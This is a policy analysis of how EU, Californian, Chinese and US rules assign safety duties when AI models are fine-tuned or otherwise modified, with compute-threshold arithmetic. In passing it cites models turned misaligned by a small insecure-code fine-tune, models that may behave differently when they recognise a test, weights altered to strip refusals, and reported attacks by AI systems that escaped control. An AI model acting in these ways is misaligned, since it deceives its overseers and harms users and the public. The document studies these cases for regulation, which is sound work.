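The Act comes closest to addressing the question in recital 109, which limits a provider's duties after "a modification or fine-tuning" to the change itself. Hacker and Holweg point out that this could cover only original developers who fine-tune their own models, or anyone who fine-tunes a model. They prefer the wider reading. An original developer often doesn't know how its customers have changed a model, so it could hardly document those changes. And if the recital covered only original developers, another company could fine-tune an advanced model on hate speech without anyone having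 to test the result.

The European Commission also accepts that someone other than the original developer can become a model's provider by modifying it. It cites the EU's guide to product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. If the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission treats this only as an "indicative criterion" that the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly.

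The European Commission's guidelines call the threshold of one-third of the original compute "indicative", so a small fine-tune that greatly increased systemic risk could still make somebody a provider. The Commission is firmer in its answers to common questions, where it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is binding, so a company with a small but dangerous fine-tune can't be sure which version a court would prefer.

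### Why the threshold is relative

A fixed number of operations would be easier to exceed with a large model than with a small one, because each training token takes more computation. The Commission chose a fraction of the original compute to treat models of different sizes equally. If a company updates all the weights, the number of parameters, P, cancels out:

> 6 × P × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × P × original tokens
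>
> new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

The treatment is equal only if the original developers used the same amount of data. The Commission's annex includes a 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens and a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion. A modifier would need to train on 12 trillion new tokens to reach the threshold for the smaller model, but only 4 trillion for the larger one.

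A company that trains an adapter can also use more tokens before it reaches the threshold. This training takes about a third less computation per token, so the company could use up to half as many tokens as the original developer, even if the adapter changed the model's behaviour as much as full fine-tuning would.

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

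> original model with systemic risk: ⅓ × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
>
> other general-purpose model: ⅓ × 10²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP

These values can be much stricter than the main rule. For an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a modifier who knows that figure can use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming responsible for the model, while one who doesn't know it can use only about a ninetieth of that.

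### A small fine-tune in numbers

Take a model with 32.5 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens:

> original training: 6 × (3.25 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP
>
> one-third threshold: ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples of insecure code in their study of emergent misalignment. Assuming 400 tokens per example and one pass through the data, fine-tuning this model on that many examples would take

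> 6 × (3.25 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

which is 2.5 million times below the threshold. The company would need 15 billion examples to reach it. At the price used earlier for SB 1047, the fine-tuning would cost about 50 cents, and reaching the threshold would cost about $1.2 million.

The study's best-known result came from GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published that model's size or training compute, so a modifier might have to use the substitute value for a model with systemic risk. Even if GPT-4o had a trillion parameters, the same fine-tuning would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/230,000 of the amount needed to make the modifier responsible.

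Lowering the fraction would not solve the problem. It would have to fall from a third to about one part in 7.5 million to cover the insecure-code run on the 32.5-billion-parameter model, and it would then also cover harmless runs of the same size.

### What a new provider must do

A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public data summary need to cover only the data it added. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

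The duties are heavier if the original model posed systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce those risks. The guidelines apply recital 109's limit to documentation and copyright, but not explicitly to risk assessment. That makes sense, since the behaviour a modifier added is hard to test separately from the rest of the model.

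A company can also become responsible without changing the model at all. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm offering somebody else's model as "PromptCompany-GPT" should count as its provider, because it is lending the model its reputation. They think a neutral name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid this. Changing a system's purpose can also make a company responsible. Hacker and Holweg say that an employer whose personnel department screens job applicants with ChatGPT becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses in employment until December 2, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

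### The original developer's own changes

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later changes count as part of the same model. The Commission considers that model's lifecycle to begin when its large pretraining run starts. If the developer trains the model further, using another 50% of the original compute, it still has one model and must update its documentation. An outside company that did the same training would become the provider of a modified model.

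Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission changed its position between the consultation draft of April 2025 and the final text. Hacker and Holweg describe the draft, which set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10²² FLOP, compared with 10²³ in the final text. The draft also used the one-third test to decide when a developer's own new version became a new model. Under the final approach, developers don't have to produce a new set of documents after a large update, but it is harder to tell which version an old assessment described.

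The draft also gave outsiders a second way to become providers. If the original training and the modification together took a model above 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time, the modifier would have become responsible even if it had used less than a third of the original compute. Take the earlier example of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that receives another 1.5 × 10²⁴:

| Who adds the compute | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
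|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Must notify the Commission | Must notify the Commission |
| Outside company | Becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk | Normally does not become a provider |

The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP in both rows. The outside company has used only 17 per cent of the original compute, and the original developer has not changed its own model, so under the final guidelines neither would normally have to notify anyone. The Commission could try to designate the modified model as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to identify a provider.

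Hacker and Holweg supported the draft's second route because it stopped companies from avoiding the heaviest duties by splitting development among several firms. The final guidelines leave that possibility open. Three firms could each add 30 per cent of the original compute, one after another, and nearly double the total without any of them adding more than a third.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the download page for the text, dates the guidelines to July 18, 2025. A July 2026 note from the law firm Mayer Brown gives two 2026 dates, April 28 and July 18, but these look like a slip rather than evidence of a revision. The note also describes the same 10²³ threshold. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, but there is no sign that it has replaced them.

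### Fine-tuning on the developer's machines

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send data and requests to OpenAI, and OpenAI kept the weights. A footnote in the guidelines leaves open who has modified the model when a customer fine-tunes it this way.

Fine-tuning of that size creates no new provider if the customer counts as the modifier. If the developer does, the modified version is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing it. Who counts as the modifier could therefore determine whether anyone has a duty to test a version that recommends crimes.

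The wording of the guidelines supports either answer. The developer does "perform" the training, which fits the lifecycle rule, but the customer is a separate company acting for its own purposes, which fits the description of a downstream modifier. It seems sensible to decide by who controls the weights, as the footnote suggests. A developer that keeps the weights can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and withdraw it, whereas the customer may be able to do little more than query it.

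If the developer counted as the modifier, it would not have to fully assess every customer's version. The Commission asks for proportionate measures, so the developer could screen all the data and test a sample of the fine-tuned models more thoroughly. This approach would not work for downloaded weights, because the original developer may never learn that someone has changed them.

### Changes that nobody has to document

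When a modification falls below the threshold, the modifier normally has no duties as a model provider, and the original developer has to update its documentation only for its own changes. As a result, nobody may be obliged to record what a small fine-tune changed, even if a customer later builds a medical chatbot on the fine-tuned model.

The Commission defends the high threshold as proportionate, saying in its answers to common questions that the rule lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". The economic argument for this is good, because the original developer can usually add a safeguard more cheaply than a thousand customers can, and most of those customers will make harmless changes.

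Another part of the Commission's reasoning is weaker. The Commission says modifiers should take over risk assessment above the threshold because the original developer can't reasonably foresee what such large changes will do. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones, yet emergent misalignment came from a very small change. Now that the finding is public, developers can include deliberately bad fine-tuning in their tests, but they can't try every dataset a customer might use.

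A brief record of the data, method and test results would close much of the gap without making every modifier a provider. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of models and their modifications, along with simpler compliance for small companies. A record would give investigators a starting point, though it would not prevent harm.

### Compute plus consequences

Hacker and Holweg also propose a different test for who becomes a provider. A modifier would normally become one if the modification meets the existing one-third compute threshold, or if a "consequence scan", a structured check, finds major new or increased risks. The test is a compromise. They reject relying on compute alone, and they also reject treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests show otherwise, because many small firms couldn't do the testing.

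The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. Because the scan does not depend on compute, it can also cover retrieval and prompts.

| Change by an outside company | One-third test | Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from an ordinary company archive | Not a provider | Not a provider |
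| Retrieval from a nuclear oversight agency's files | Not a provider | Probably a provider |
| Ordinary system prompt | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| System prompt telling the model to produce hate speech | Not a provider | May be a provider |
| Small fine-tune on well-curated industrial data | Not a provider | Usually not a provider |
| Small fine-tune on hate speech | Not a provider | Provider |
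| RLHF | Provider only above a third | Provider unless tests show that risks are stable |
| Changing weights to remove refusals | Provider only above a third | Usually a provider |

They would match the duties to the type of risk. A significant increase in an ordinary risk, such as false accusations against real people, would trigger the documentation and copyright duties. Only a change in systemic risk would trigger the safety duties that apply to the most advanced models.

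This fits the experimental evidence better than compute does, but a scan works only if somebody thinks to look for the right failure. Somebody checking the insecure-code data would probably have expected the model to write vulnerable software, not to praise Nazi ideology. Only tests of the finished model would have revealed the wider effect, and a quick scan is meant to spare small firms most of that testing.

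The company would also be judging its own status, and would have a strong reason to find no major risk. Hacker and Holweg themselves advise companies that don't build large models to stay out of the heaviest category. A regulator could require companies to keep the scan on file, so that the regulator could at least check their reasoning after an accident.

Provider status is also poorly suited to dealing with harmful prompts. A company that tells a chatbot to deceive its users has no new training data to summarise, so the ordinary provider duties would require little more than documenting the prompt. A rule on deceptive systems would address the problem more directly.

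### Liability for harm

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI, and member states must write the changes into national law by December 2026. The directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should take the meaning of "substantial modification" from the AI Act, so that anyone who becomes a new provider also becomes a new manufacturer.

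The new manufacturer would not be liable for a defect outside the part it changed. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data. National law still governs discrimination and defamation, and can make a company pay for careless changes whether or not the company counts as a provider or manufacturer.

Using one definition for both laws would be simpler, but any flaw in the test would then affect both. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on a few thousand conversations and its advice then injures a user. If courts adopted the one-third rule, the company would not count as a manufacturer, even if the unmodified model never gave that advice. The Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so courts don't have to adopt the rule. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, a scan that identified the danger could make the company a manufacturer.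 If both the original model and the changes contributed to the injury, the company and the original model's developer could be jointly liable.

### California, China and US export controls

California's SB 53 usually requires more computation than the EU's one-third test before a modifier becomes responsible. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of their own on it. A company that fine-tunes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore need more than 10²⁶ of its own, whereas the EU test requires about 6.7 × 10²⁵. The EU threshold is higher when the original model took more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

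California's definition can also leave a model without a responsible developer. If one company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total is above 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much. The Commission's draft addressed the same problem with its combined count.

China's rules depend more on the method of adaptation. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires a safety assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. An application that directly calls a model already on file, such as through an API, can use a simpler local registration. In practice, a service that fine-tunes the model generally needs its own filing. This approach can cover a fine-tune that costs 50 cents, but it also burdens a company that only wants a model to write in its house style. A company that calls a filed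 model and adds a risky document store may still qualify for the simpler registration.

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of advanced closed models. It exempted models whose weights were public. If a company trained a public model further and kept the result private, the rule's treatment of the new model depended on the scale of the further training. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

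A test based on weights suits export controls better than safety duties, because export controls are meant to stop a valuable file from leaving the country. A system prompt adds little to that file's value but can still make the product unsafe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce model providers' duties. Through its AI Office, it can demand information, evaluate models, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Days before the powers took effect, the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

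Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The last channel could help a company that suspects a fault in a model it has modified or built into a product.

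In October, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases. By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

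These inquiries concern companies that build their own models. No case against a downstream modifier appears to be public, so the one-third rule remains untested. Enforcing it would require reliable compute figures from both the modifier and the original developer. Uuk summarises an open letter whose signatories warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify their compute claims.

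## Which changes call for a new safety assessment

A safety assessment describes a system as it was when it was tested. If the system changes, the findings may no longer hold, even if the change doesn't count as training and the same company remains responsible. Several laws and company policies therefore have separate criteria for when to assess a system again.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

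Before a company sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, it must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects its compliance or intended purpose. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, this applies even if the modified system stays with the organisation that already uses it.

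The European Commission's *Recital 128* seems to set a lower threshold, since it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the EU's guide to product rules, a company doing a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect.

CERRE, a think tank on regulation, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes to the same tool are harder to classify:

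- The retailer uses it for every job it advertises, not only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups.
- It lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a settings page that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

Changing the shortlist score alters no code and no weights, but it may change who gets an interview more than the retraining does.

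The test is also somewhat circular, because the retailer has to measure the tool's fairness again to find out whether retraining affected it, and that is a good part of what a new assessment would involve. CERRE suggests that regulators publish lists of changes that do and don't qualify, as they already do for software in medical devices. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

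Small changes can add up, too. Suppose that each monthly retraining cuts the share of older applicants on the shortlist by 1 per cent of its previous value. After a year, the share is

> 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

of what it was, a fall of 11 per cent, although no single update looked important. CERRE floats a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. Its members include Apple and Microsoft, and it generally wants routine updates left alone, so its willingness to consider such a check carries some weight.

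### New dates, and a rule for older systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Standards and national authorities were not ready for the original date. The rule on repeating assessments will have little practical effect until companies have to carry out the first ones.

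Under the Omnibus, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by those dates only after "significant changes in their designs". One sale is enough to put a system on the market, so a vendor that sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes.

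The law firm COBALT notes in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that the regulation does not specify how large a design change must be to count as significant. "Significant change" is a different test from "substantial modification", because an older system may have no initial assessment in which its maker could have planned an update. The rule gives vendors a reason to leave old systems unchanged, which could delay safety improvements as well as other updates.

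### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid reassessing a change by planning for it in the first assessment. Under Article 43(4), this also applies to systems that continue to learn after release, as long as the provider determined the changes beforehand and recorded them in the technical documentation. A system that updates its weights every night might therefore never need a new assessment if its learning stays within the limits the provider assessed. An unplanned edit to its instructions might still require one. CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice, since a broader first assessment leaves fewer changes to reassess later.

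The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out this idea in more detail for medical devices. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining its AI can be such a change. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise changes ahead of time through a "predetermined change control plan". The agency's guidance of December 2024 asks for three things:

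- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the results an update must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If a later update follows the plan and keeps the device within its intended use, the manufacturer records the update and releases it without a new submission. In an early example from February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications.

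A monitor for intensive-care patients shows how such a plan could work. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software on new patients to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. Suppose the plan requires the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for detection to be at least 90 per cent, on a test set of 400 patients who became unstable:

> lower end = rate − 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ 400)
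>
> version A detects 372 (93.0%): lower end 90.5%
>
> version B detects 366 (91.5%): lower end 88.8%

The manufacturer can release version A if it also passes the plan's other tests, but not version B, even though B detected more than 90 per cent of the emergencies. This decision does not depend on the amount of training or the number of weights changed.

A plan can still miss effects outside the device. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, a second uses the score to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The same score now means something slightly different, so the other two systems may work worse even though nobody has changed them. No single product has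 had a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should test the three systems together.

### California's "substantially modified version"

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The developer must publish the report before or at the same time as the release (Mayer Brown, 2025). The report contains fairly basic information, including the release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses (ZwillGen). Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

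The statute does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain, in the safety framework they must publish, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies using different criteria could therefore make the same change and disagree about whether it needs a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they do not have to publish their criteria.

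The California Legislature requires a large developer to write a framework and comply with it, so a trigger that a company chose for itself can become a legal obligation. The company can change the trigger later, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing them. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do so, with two levels of assessment. The provider runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at preset points that can depend on time, training compute, run-time computation, who has access to the model, or its "affordances", meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. Bad results can lead to a full assessment, which the provider must also carry out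 before first release and whenever certain later conditions arise.

Measure 7.6 of the code sets out those conditions. A provider has to update its model report, the document that justifies releasing the model, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include material changes in the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances through further post-training, access to additional tools or more run-time computation. New uses, serious incidents and better testing methods can also be grounds for an update.

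The code therefore covers most of the adaptation methods that a count of training compute leaves out. A provider that makes a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. The two levels help with the circularity of the high-risk test, since a less demanding test can show whether a more demanding one is necessary.

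However, the word "materially" leaves the provider a lot of discretion, and the code applies to few companies. Its lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

### Triggers in company frameworks

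The safety frameworks of these three companies originally relied on "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods:

> effective compute = training compute × improvement in efficiency

A model trained with twice as many operations, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute of its predecessor. Later versions of the frameworks rely less on this measure.

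| Company | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months. 2024: a fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements | February 2026: a risk report every three to six months, and further analysis on releasing a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | December 2023: every twofold rise in effective compute | April 2025: a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability which existing safeguards don't address |
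| Google DeepMind | May 2024: every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | September 2025: first release of a frontier model, then any version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Anthropic explained in its 2024 policy that it counted months because it did not yet have a more precise metric for what fine-tuning and better prompting had added. A fixed interval is easy to check and catches gradual improvement, but six months count the same regardless of how much the model has changed.

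OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the most detail on changes that need no training. It calls for a new assessment if letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding significant new features means that the existing report no longer reasonably applies. It also covers small updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

### Three changes compared

Suppose a company makes three changes to a system it is already responsible for. It trains a small LoRA adapter on 6,000 examples, gives the system a web browser, and rewrites the system prompt. The company did not plan for any of these changes, except in the FDA row, where it has a plan that allows retraining. The table gives the likely result in each case.

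| Regime | Small LoRA fine-tune | Web-browsing tool | Rewritten system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, assessed high-risk system | New assessment if compliance or purpose changes | Same test, more likely met | Same test, not met by a change of tone |
| AI Act, older high-risk system | Unclear | Full compliance if the design change is significant | Probably no action |
| FDA | No new submission if the update follows the plan | Probably a new submission | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
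| SB 53 | Probably no action | Depends on the developer's criteria | Probably no action |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report if capabilities or tendencies change materially | Updated report if the effect is material | Updated report if the effect is material |
| Anthropic | Normally waits for the next periodic report | Normally waits for the next periodic report | Normally waits for the next periodic report |
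| OpenAI | Action only after an unexpectedly large gain in capability | New assessment if the old report no longer applies | Probably no action |
| Google DeepMind | New assessment if performance rises materially | New assessment if it adds a meaningful capability | Probably no action |

**The fine-tune** is the change for which these rules are most likely to give the wrong result. If the 6,000 examples teach a house style, there is little to assess. But if they contain insecure code like that in Betley and colleagues' experiment, the model may start recommending crimes without becoming any more capable, so a trigger based on capability could miss it. The Code of Practice handles this case better because it also covers changes in a model's tendencies.

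A light test could catch the problem, but only with enough questions of the right kind. If 6 per cent of answers are misaligned, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of seeing none is

> in 10 answers: 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54%
>
> in 50 answers: 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

A larger sample doesn't help if the questions are the wrong ones, as in Domingues and colleagues' tests of insecure code.

**The browser** does not change the model's weights, but tools can greatly increase what a model can do. It can also bring in information that nobody considered in the first assessment. For example, a hiring tool with web access might look up applicants' social media accounts, which affects the data it relies on and its fairness. CERRE lists external tools among the changes that may affect compliance. SB 53 is harder to apply because it refers to a modified version of a model, and a developer could argue that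 a browser modifies only the product around the model.

Changes to **the system prompt** range from trivial to significant. A politer greeting needs no new assessment under any of these rules. An instruction that unlocks new capabilities is on CERRE's list, and one that removes a safeguard could undermine the justification in a model report. A prompt can also change a system's purpose. If new instructions make a general office assistant rank job applicants, it needs a first conformity assessment, because it has no previously assessed purpose to compare with the new one.

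Agents make that comparison even harder. CERRE describes an assistant with tools that ends up performing a high-risk task, such as sorting applicants, while pursuing a broader goal. The Act's test depends on someone having decided to change the system's purpose, and in this case nobody did.

Companies also test changes on real users before deciding whether to keep them. A vendor might send one applicant in a hundred to an updated hiring tool and compare the results. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so such a trial could count as putting a modified system into use. For high-risk systems, the Act provides a separate route for these trials, which requires a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, whose developers routinely test new versions on the public.

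## Where safety obligations should attach

A safety duty can attach to a change in a model's weights, to what the model can do, to the finished product or to the company behind it. Weight changes are the simplest of these triggers to apply.

### The case for weight changes

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

Safety duties should attach to changes in a model's weights. A safety duty needs a trigger that somebody can check before harm occurs. Weight updates are separate, recorded events, and few organisations make them. Most of the dangerous changes to a model also come through its weights.

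A rule that attaches safety obligations to any change in a model's weights is practical because nobody has to argue about whether the change was "material". An inspector can compare hashes of two model files and learn within minutes whether any weight differs.

The argument for an advance trigger is fairly strong, although duties to report incidents and pay compensation work without one. Defenders seem right to reply that these duties come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

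The claim that few organisations are involved is true of pretraining but not of fine-tuning. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Defenders of the trigger could limit it to large updates, but it would then miss the small fine-tunes that caused emergent misalignment. Limiting it to updates of the most capable models works better, though it would still cover every company that fine-tuned one of those models to write in its house style.

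The claim about dangerous changes is doubtful, because retrieved documents and tools can make a model less safe or more capable while its weights stay fixed. Defenders reasonably reply that a prompt or tool mostly draws on abilities that training put into the weights, so a rigorous enough test of the weights should reveal those abilities in advance. That is a reason to test models with tools attached. But no tester can try every tool, and a document store can supply knowledge that the weights lack.

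Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because most weight changes could still be harmless. Suppose that developers make 20,000 weight changes in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and 80,000 changes to prompts, documents and tools, 5 of them dangerous. A rule that required an assessment after every weight change would give

> dangerous changes caught: 20 ÷ 25 = 80%
>
> assessments that find a danger: 20 ÷ 20,000 = 0.1%

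The numbers are invented, but a low rate of dangerous changes would produce the same pattern. This pattern makes the trigger easier to defend for a duty that takes little work, such as logging the change, than for a full assessment.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a good criterion for safety obligations should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. A criterion based on weight changes does well only on ease of measurement. A company could avoid it by training the same behaviour into a soft prompt or a cache instead of the weights.

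### Measured capability

A duty could instead apply once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, however it gained the ability. This would cover a distilled student model or an agent with new tools, and would exempt most fine-tuning for house style.

The difficulty is that somebody has to run the tests, and can do so only after making the change. Negative results are also hard to interpret. A model that fails a test today may pass with a better scaffold or more time to reason, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Developers can leave a safety margin for later improvements, but they have to guess its size.

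Testing before release also requires enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement would be effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had the capacity to do the testing. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Government testing may work for five laboratories, but not for 18,000 organisations that modify their models.

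Lawmakers must also decide what level of danger is unacceptable. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Even with precise thresholds, a regulator would have to forecast the damage from a model that had not yet caused any.

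A pure capability trigger would also miss emergent misalignment, so the tests would have to cover a model's tendencies too.

### The deployed system

Rules on the deployed system apply to everything the user interacts with, including the prompt, documents, tools and filters. They could cover the case of the factory with the obsolete manual, which a rule about weights would not cover.

Duties on the system would apply to an enormous number of firms, many with nobody qualified to test an AI system. The AI Act reduces that number by listing high-risk uses, but an agent may drift into a listed use without anyone planning it. Firms that build on someone else's model may also know little about it. Williams and colleagues point out that a customer with only API access may weaken a safeguard without noticing, and may be unable to repair it. A duty on the system therefore works only if the model's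 developer has to share what it knows about the model.

Another limit is that a rule about products on the market would not apply until a company starts selling, and the company can use a model internally for months before that.

### The company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for entity-based regulation, which places duties on the companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of on particular models. A regulator would not have to decide whether an adapter, a merged model or a nightly update counts as a new model, because the company's duties would cover all of them. Those duties could also cover models the company never releases and efficient models that fall below a compute threshold.

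Lawmakers must then choose which companies to cover, and in the US they have tended to use revenue. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required gross revenue above $50 million before a company counted as a "frontier developer", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and New York use revenue only to identify large developers. The federal draft would not have covered a start-up that had raised $2 billion but sold nothing, however capable its model, while a threshold based on research spending would.

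Neither measure would cover a firm of ten people that removes the refusals from a downloaded model. Defenders can reply that the worst dangers will appear first at the largest companies, and that other laws can deal with everyone else. That reply is weaker if a very capable model's weights are public, because modifying the model then takes little money.

Large companies might also split into separate entities. Williams and colleagues describe a developer that sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune a model on data the parent company may not use. They suggest placing responsibility on whoever has economic control over the work.

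### Start with the original developer

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments act in sequence instead of relying on a single trigger. Governments should first publish voluntary guidance for original developers and modifiers. When governments regulate original developers, they should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models and to guard against the riskiest changes, which could mean vetting customers or monitoring fine-tuning data. A developer might also have to block any fine-tuning that uses more than a tenth of the model's original training compute, or run extra checks before allowing it.

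Duties on modifiers would come later, if modified models still caused enough harm. The practical reason is that original developers are few and well funded, while modifiers are numerous and varied, and compliance costs fall hardest on small modifiers.

Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that one reason is the difficulty of proving that a modification caused the harm. If so, the scarcity is not very reassuring. EU food law, one of their comparisons, requires each business to know who supplied a product and who received it next. Without a similar record of each model's origin and changes, waiting for evidence of harm would not produce much.

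They also sketch a test for deciding which modifiers might eventually have duties. It applies only if the original model is already regulated. The modifier must then have knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, or have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. They suggest setting the compute figure very high at first, for example at 10 per cent of the threshold that brings original models under the rules:

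> original threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP: 10²⁴ FLOP for modifiers
>
> original threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP: 10²⁵ FLOP for modifiers

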